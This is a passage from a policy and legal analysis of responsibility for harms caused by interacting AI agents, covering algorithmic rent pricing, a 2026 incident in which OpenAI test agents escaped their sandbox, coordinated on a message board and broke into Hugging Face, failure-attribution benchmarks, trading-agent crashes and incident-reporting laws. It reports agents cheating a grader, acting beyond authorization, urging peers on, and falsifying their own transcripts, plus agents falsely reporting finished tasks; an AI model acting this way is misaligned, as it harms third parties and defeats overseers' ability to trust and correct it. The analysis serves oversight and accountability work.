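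Clark and Ershov also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. This could work for language models, but the test would have to include realistic competitors and the information the deployer plans to give the model. Testing a pricing agent alone would reveal little, as would testing the flash crash's selling algorithm without the traders who resold its contracts.

Companies may still have to understand what they deploy. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice (DOJ), who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But asking the model is not enough to understand it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still charge collusive prices.

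### RealPage, a supplier that enforcers could name

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the DOJ alleged that RealPage used confidential information from competing landlords to set rents, included features that limited rent cuts, and hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information. Common Dreams reported a White House estimate that this kind of pricing cost American renters nearly $4 billion in 2023.

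The DOJ's case against RealPage was much easier to bring than one against the German petrol stations would have been. RealPage was an intermediary that handled data from all the landlords, so the DOJ did not have to show that separate programs had learned to cooperate. The DOJ also sued six large landlords, according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had drawn attention to the software.

RealPage settled an antitrust suit with the Department of Justice in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company must remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will oversee its compliance. The settlement lasts up to seven years and requires RealPage's pricing advisers to stop passing on non-public data from unrelated landlords,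 according to the law firm Reed Smith. RISMedia (2025) reported that RealPage has consistently denied breaking the law and said that the changes were "already made or planned".

Lawyers disagree about how much the settlement will change. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and advised landlords that they could carry on mostly as before. That may underestimate the effect on companies that pool confidential data. But the settlement targets shared data and particular features, not high rents themselves, so it offers little protection against separate programs that read publicly advertised rents and learn not to undercut one another.

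Recent state laws also focus on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025, covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The law makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. They must still prove the conspiracy or coercion. A New York law from the same year applies only to rental housing and targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents or lease terms. Two petrol stations with separately built pricing programs would fall outside the New York law, and probably outside California's.

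## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many systems interacted, as in the flash crash, but OpenAI had developed all of them, was running them and held the records of what they did, so few harms involving hundreds of agents are likely to be much easier to trace.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

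Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. One began leaving messages on an internal service that the others could reach, and this grew into a message board.

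Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they got the answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

| Date (2026) | Event |
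|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and begin running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agent was behind it |
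| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own models and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

### From one agent to 1,200

Early accounts left the number of agents unclear. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario its industry had been forecasting, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of models, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Bloomberg put the number of models at three.

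One model can run thousands of agents at once, just as many firms can run copies of one trading program, so a model is not the same as an agent. But Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical account was still describing a single, rather cautious "agent". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a California hearing on 10 August, referred to "the agent" in one place and two models in another.

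Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the full numbers in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent between them. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report also mentions a third model, but dates its activity to 19 July, in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems.

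Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its servers, but not the message board the agents used to divide up the work. If victims were the only ones required to report such attacks, the authorities would probably have received a report of a single, very fast attacker.

### What the group added

Unlike the four sellers, these agents were already misbehaving individually. In May, during training, an agent working alone tried to get onto the internet because its task depended on files it could not open. A few days later another used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a missing file. Working as a group may still have escalated the agents' misbehavior from cheating on a test to breaking into another company.

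The clearest effect of the agents' interaction was that they shared information. On the morning of 11 July, the agent that had found the logins the day before discovered a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

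Agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. Some coordinating agents recruited volunteers for this from agents about to run out of time. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Some evidence suggests that agents also weakened one another's restraint. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that had paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as permission.

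But agents could also restrain one another. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. A few agents refused to join the attack. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead.

These quotations don't show how often an agent joined because others had. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers or the group. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also omit what drove its behaviour.

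The agents were also mostly copies of one model taking the same test. If a thousand copies learn of the same opportunity, they may all take it for the same reason, without being swayed by the others' example. They would still have needed the message board to learn about it. So the evidence that the group spread information is much stronger than the evidence that it created peer pressure.

One way to separate the two would be to return an agent to the moment before it joined, remove the other agents' remarks about taking part but leave the technical information, and run it many times. Engineers ran similar simulations after the Iberian blackout. This was the best test available, but the outside investigators couldn't try it with the main model because OpenAI had encrypted the model and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution, since the model had just attacked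 another company.

The break-in probably did not depend on any single agent. Agents repeatedly made the same discoveries independently, so if one had been missing, another might well have found the logins. The message board was also replaceable. OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one on 6 July while repairing the service, and agents built a new one about a day after testing resumed.

### How OpenAI recognized its own agents

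OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. While investigating, the staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service.

When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in on its own systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack by itself from the server name. Instead, the two companies made the connection because of an alert about something else.

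Investigators could then use OpenAI's logs to trace individual actions. Wijk and colleagues randomly selected 100 messages from the board and searched for their senders in about 1,300 agent transcripts. They traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them, and found a likely sender for six more. CFTC economists had a similar advantage with the E-Mini in 2010, because one exchange held all the orders. If the agents had come from several developers, the investigators would have needed logs from several companies.

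The outside report appeared 44 days after the attack ended, compared with 147 days for the official account of the flash crash. The investigators had one source of records and used AI agents to read the transcripts, which were often millions of words long. This took about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

They also depended on OpenAI choosing to tell the public, which KQED noted no law required. Its disclosure led to others. Kyla Guru, a manager at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the incident had prompted the company to review 141,000 of its own test logs, and that it found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). But voluntary disclosure can be selective. In September the San Francisco news site Mission Local cited a Reuters report that tied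 OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

OpenAI could be faulted without dividing the fault among 700 agents, just as the SEC did not have to choose among Knight Capital's employees. OpenAI had set up the test and had several warnings. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and unauthorized internet access in late May. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

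OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not understand the significance of the messages. Before the attack, it was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in this test. It says its monitoring system as of late August, which included changes made since the attack, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It has also conceded that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The case for negligence seems fairly strong, and it doesn't depend on which agent did what.

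### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days, and they began with about 80 transcripts that it had selected. By early August they had about 285, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set for a third visit in mid-August, and the investigators only then discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

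At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. By 19 July agents had gained enough control of the system that stored the message board that they could have edited its messages, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering unlikely but could not exclude it. The regulators who reconstructed the flash crash also had incomplete records, but the trading programs had not been trying to alter them.

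The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They had no specific evidence that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. This excluded the first message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

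The independent report is much more informative about the agents than about the company. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about "OpenAI's organizational failures".

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

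### California's response

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED had already reported that the law's definitions exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

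A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible but odd to apply here, because the company's own AI agents were the attackers.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener was then running for Congress and had an obvious interest in being proved right. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

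Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

In August, OpenAI also said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

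A duty to report the break-in within fifteen days would not have made OpenAI disclose it sooner. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. A duty to report the earlier warnings could have made more difference, because OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission more than a month before they attacked anyone else.

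## Tracing a failure among AI agents from different developers

Investigators could trace individual messages in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had developed the agents, was running them and held their logs. Most agents depend on several organisations. One company trains the model, another may write the software that connects it to email and files, and a third rents out the computer it runs on. The agent's owner may not control any of them. When two such agents interact and something goes wrong, each of these parties has only part of the evidence.

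### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to break them. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model memory, tools and a schedule. Each agent had its own virtual machine and communicated with people and other agents mostly through email or the chat service Discord. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

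Even in this small experiment, a single agent called Ash relied on its owner, the developer of Kimi, the maintainers of OpenClaw, a cloud host, Discord and an email provider.

The study has eleven main case studies. In some of them, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents shared libellous claims among themselves. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the provider supplies the model, the owner sets up the agent and controls its permissions, and non-owners can talk to the agent but have no authority over it. Suppose a non-owner tells one agent a lie about somebody, and that agent repeats it to a second agent, which publishes it. The non-owner, two owners and two providers may all have contributed.

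Shapira and colleagues do not say how to divide responsibility among such people. They use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of humans and institutions, not of agents. They describe the question of who answers for downstream harm as unresolved and want legal scholars and policymakers to take it up urgently.

The study is more useful on the quality of the evidence. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers also found that people could impersonate an agent's owner, so the name on a message did not prove who had sent it. They could check such things because they controlled the machines, but an outsider with only the chat log would have had to rely on what the agent said.

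The experiment was also easier to investigate than a real incident would be, because one research group had set up all the agents. The Kimi agents and the Claude agents were on separate Discord servers, so the study offers little evidence about how agents from different developers affect one another.

### Naming the agent and the step

Engineers who build teams of agents already face a smaller version of this problem. When a team fails at a task, the engineers want to know which agent went wrong and when, but the log may be too long to read. In automated failure attribution, a program analyzes the log to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure.

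*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents asked to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. Code run in one step correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. The wrong town therefore appears in several steps of the log, although only that agent's step introduced it.

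The usual test for such programs is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, 58 from a hand-built team of agents called Magentic-One and 126 from teams that another program assembled. For each log, experts agreed on which agent made the decisive error and at which step. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is the but-for test applied to the steps in a log.

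*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the best methods so far. The program maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps, then works backwards from the failed answer. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It selects up to four possible causes and uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Guo and colleagues' program focuses on the points where one agent uses another's information, and checks whether the receiving agent introduced a mistake, passed one on or corrected one.

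| Method | Right agent (hand-built team) | Right step (hand-built team) | Right agent (assembled teams) | Right step (assembled teams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Language model reads the whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |

A model that was simply shown the log identified the step about as accurately as guessing would. The newer methods are much better, although 33% of the hand-built team's logs is only 19 logs. A program that names the right agent three times out of four gives an engineer a useful place to start, but it would be poor evidence against a company, since about one accusation in four would be false.

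Better models may raise these scores, but progress has been uneven. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right step in only 7% of the hand-built team's logs when it did not have the correct answer to the task. *DoVer* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found the right step around 20% of the time, even with improved instructions. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, an old model, and worse results with three newer open-weight models. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

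Access to the agents' working environment can also help. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that investigates failures on software tasks by running code and tests in a sandbox, instead of only reading the log. Its best version scored 0.83 and human annotators scored 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Someone investigating an incident involving several firms would need each firm's permission to do the same.

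The experts' answers are also open to question. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step had caused the failure. One expert might think that the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The researchers argue that models have scored badly largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. When they asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views.

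This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help anyone who has to assign blame. The experts had complete logs, no employer to protect and a task with a known goal, and they still disagreed. Two companies in a dispute could easily find experts to support each side.

### Failures without a decisive error

A program could get a perfect score on Who&When and still be unable to explain a harm caused by interacting systems, because such a harm may not come from one decisive error.

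In the crash with three sellers, all three sales are decisive, and the benchmark's right answer would be the order that arrived first, perhaps by only a millisecond. With four sellers, no single sale is decisive, so there is no right answer, but a program built to name one agent would still name one.

A better program could look for combinations of steps. Holding back any two of the four sellers would have prevented the collapse, so each pair is a possible answer. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Logs from the hand-built team have up to 130 steps, which makes 8,385 possible pairs and 357,760 groups of three. Investigators would need to narrow the search, for example by looking only at agents that reacted to the same event.

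Who&When also assumes that there was an error to correct. In the benchmark, all the agents in a log are working on one task for one user, so everyone can agree that a wrong answer is a failure. But when two pricing agents learn not to undercut each other, both have succeeded from their owners' point of view. The only people harmed are the customers, who gave the agents no task. Agents in a market also don't take turns, as the agents in these logs do.

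*Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, builds in the assumption of a single error more firmly. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's designers made each one by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. There is no dispute about the labels, because the designers know what caused each failure. Every failure also has one decisive error by construction.

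Guo and colleagues' program found the faulty step in 81% of the Magentic-One runs with a planted error, compared with 31% of the runs in which the same agents failed without one. Run length may explain some of the gap, since accuracy on planted errors dropped to 56% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Another part of the gap probably arises because natural failures have messier causes.

### Who holds the records

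*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's mistake to an organisation's habits. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

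Contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors often occur together. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, weak filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the agent made a cognitive error when it treated the page's text as an order. Fixing any of the three might have prevented the leak, and a different organisation would be responsible for each fix.

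To find out which factors mattered, Ezell and colleagues would collect logs of the agent's activity, including its written reasoning, along with documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. Its list adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated to whom, and the messages between agents. When several firms are involved, each will usually hold only some of these records.

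| Record | A question it could answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, written reasoning and actions | Did the agent misunderstand its task? | The deployer, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |
| Standing instructions and surrounding software | Did the instructions encourage the behaviour? | The deployer or its software supplier |
| Training data and methods | Would every copy of the model do this? | The developer |
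| Tool permissions, versions and faults | Did a tool fail or return something false? | The company that runs the tool, and the deployer |
| Memory | Did somebody plant an instruction weeks ago? | The deployer or its cloud host |
| Messages between agents | Which agent asked the other to act? | The platform, with partial copies at each deployer |

Each deployer can read only its own agent's reasoning. The platform can see the agents' messages to each other but not the reasoning behind them. The developer of an open-weight model may have no record of what the model wrote, because the deployer can run it without the developer's knowledge. So if one party refuses to share its records, it could leave a gap that nobody else can fill. Spanish power companies' reluctance to share data held up the blackout inquiry in a similar way.

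Even with the records, investigators may be unable to explain a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company was unsure why. It suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI struggled to explain the behaviour of one model to which it had complete access, so outsiders will find it harder to explain the behaviour of two models from different developers.

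Separate logs also rely on separate clocks. Suppose one firm's log records its agent raising a price at 12:00:00.4, and a competitor's log records its agent doing the same at 12:00:00.9. If the clocks might differ by a second, nobody can tell which agent led and which followed. Investigators of the flash crash had this problem even with stock exchanges, whose clocks are much more accurate than those of most companies.

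Some logs will be gone before anyone asks for them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify entries for tool calls, memory or delegation. An attacker who plants false memories gradually might go unnoticed for more than six months. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep the relevant records and give them to investigators on request. Public databases of AI incidents can't replace these records, because companies contribute voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

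### Many deployers, one model

The developer is a more obvious suspect when many firms use its model and their agents do the same thing at once. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses, so one input can make them all fail together. Their report covers only agents under one organisation's control, but they expect the problems to multiply when the agents belong to different organisations.

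Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that the papers on 12 of them reported using a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. This overstates how alike trading agents are today, because the designs are research prototypes and four of the seven with published code now have settings for newer models.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether it matters which model the agents share. They gave models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna), DeepSeek and Google 300 shares each and a fake headline claiming that regulators were investigating the company. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, and when the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved in these ways, and tested it with the fake headline and, separately, with a large sell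 order like the one in 2010.

| Agents in the market | Average fall after the fake headline | Average fall after the 2010-sized sell order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 using Gemini | 9.5% | 10.8% |

After the headline, the choice of developer made almost no difference. A market with equal numbers of agents on each model also crashed (the price fell by at least 5%) in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. So agents can act alike without sharing a model. These agents read the same headline, and all three developers' models responded to such news by selling.

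Whether any one developer was a but-for cause of these crashes depends on the number of agents. In the mixed market with 200 agents, each developer's model controls about 67. Without one developer's agents, about 133 would remain, and even 150 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 30% of runs, so each developer is probably a but-for cause. With 400 agents, about 267 would remain, which is usually enough for a crash, so no developer is a but-for cause. The cases with three and four sellers differ in the same way.

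The large sell order is a much better case for treating a developer as a common cause. DeepSeek's model tended to sell after a steep price fall once its holding had lost money, and 400 agents using it nearly doubled the size of the crash. Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so if every deployer had chosen it instead, the crash would have been no deeper than it was without agents.

The models also differed on a 2013 hoax posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. With a president's name removed from the message, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold. Luna almost always held its shares on this hoax and on a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually noting that the news needed confirmation. This difference matters for fault as well as causation, because a developer can hardly argue that selling was the only reasonable response if a competitor's model waited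 for confirmation.

But deployers' choices also mattered. When Wang and Saxena told some of the Luna agents to behave as momentum traders, who sell when prices fall, 400 Luna agents turned a moderate sell order into a crash in every run, whereas they never did with the standard instructions. The timing of decisions also had a large effect. The agents normally made a decision every four minutes. When each agent instead had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the share of runs in which 400 agents crashed the market after the headline fell from 100% to 13%, though 600 agents still crashed it in 97% of runs.

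Two simple rules prevented nearly all the damage. One froze new orders after a sharp fall, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost too much. Both worked outside the model, so a deployer or broker could have added them regardless of which developer's model the agent used. None of the seven published programs enforced a loss limit of this kind. Selling automatically after a 3% loss, a more familiar precaution, made the damage far worse because each wave of sales pushed more agents past that threshold.

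These results come from a simplified market in one thinly traded share, where each agent sold everything in a single order. When the agents split each sale into four orders, 200 of them no longer caused a crash. It also takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the number of AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The agents would all have to hold the same share and use the same model, which is unlikely for most shares but not for the most popular ones.

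So a shared model can make its developer a common cause, but does not always. An investigator would have to separate the model's effect from the effects of the news, the instructions and the missing limits. One way, based on Wang and Saxena's method, would be to give the same events to agents using a different model and see whether they still act together. If they do, the shared model explains little. To run this test, the investigator would need the deployers' instructions, and the developer would need to have kept the version of the model that the original agents used.

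A developer can also notice the pattern before release by testing hundreds of copies of its model on the same headline, much as Wang and Saxena did from outside. Being able to run this test would make it harder for the developer to claim after a crash that it didn't know about the pattern.

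## Whether current reporting rules would oblige anyone to disclose

A developer that learned its model had contributed to a market crash might not have to tell anyone. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report even that their agents have escaped a test and hacked somebody. Companies left to choose have been slow to disclose. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, by emailing a general public inbox, that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

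The rules that come closest to covering interacting agents are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and two duties in the EU's AI Act.

### Who must report, and by when

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Link between the system and the harm | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery | "Materially contribute" for mass harm, "causing" for loss of control | Since January 2026 |
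| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | Same as California | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other harms | "Directly or indirectly" | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | "Directly or indirectly" | Yes |

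AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The duty to report incidents falls on whoever trained the model, not on deployers. A developer does not have to report an incident that involves only its smaller models, although California encourages it to. Both states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, except that New York's rises to $3 million after the first.

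California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. Under both laws, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish how they identify incidents, but neither law sets a minimum standard for how they do so, so the reporting period may never start for a developer that doesn't check whether its model played a part in a crash.

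In the EU, Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk system. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A trading firm that builds an agent on someone else's model could therefore be the agent's provider, so the reporting duty can apply to companies that the American laws don't cover.

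Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due within 15 days of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

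Article 73 was to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission took comments on the draft guidance until November 2025 but does not seem to have published a final version. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its date may not have moved, but it probably has little practical effect while the other high-risk rules are postponed.

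The second European duty, in Article 55, applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The words "keep track of" suggest that a developer cannot just wait to be told about incidents.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's law lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

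### What California and New York count as an incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

The definition covers four kinds of event. The first two are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and only it could cover a purely financial loss.

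A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
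- it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

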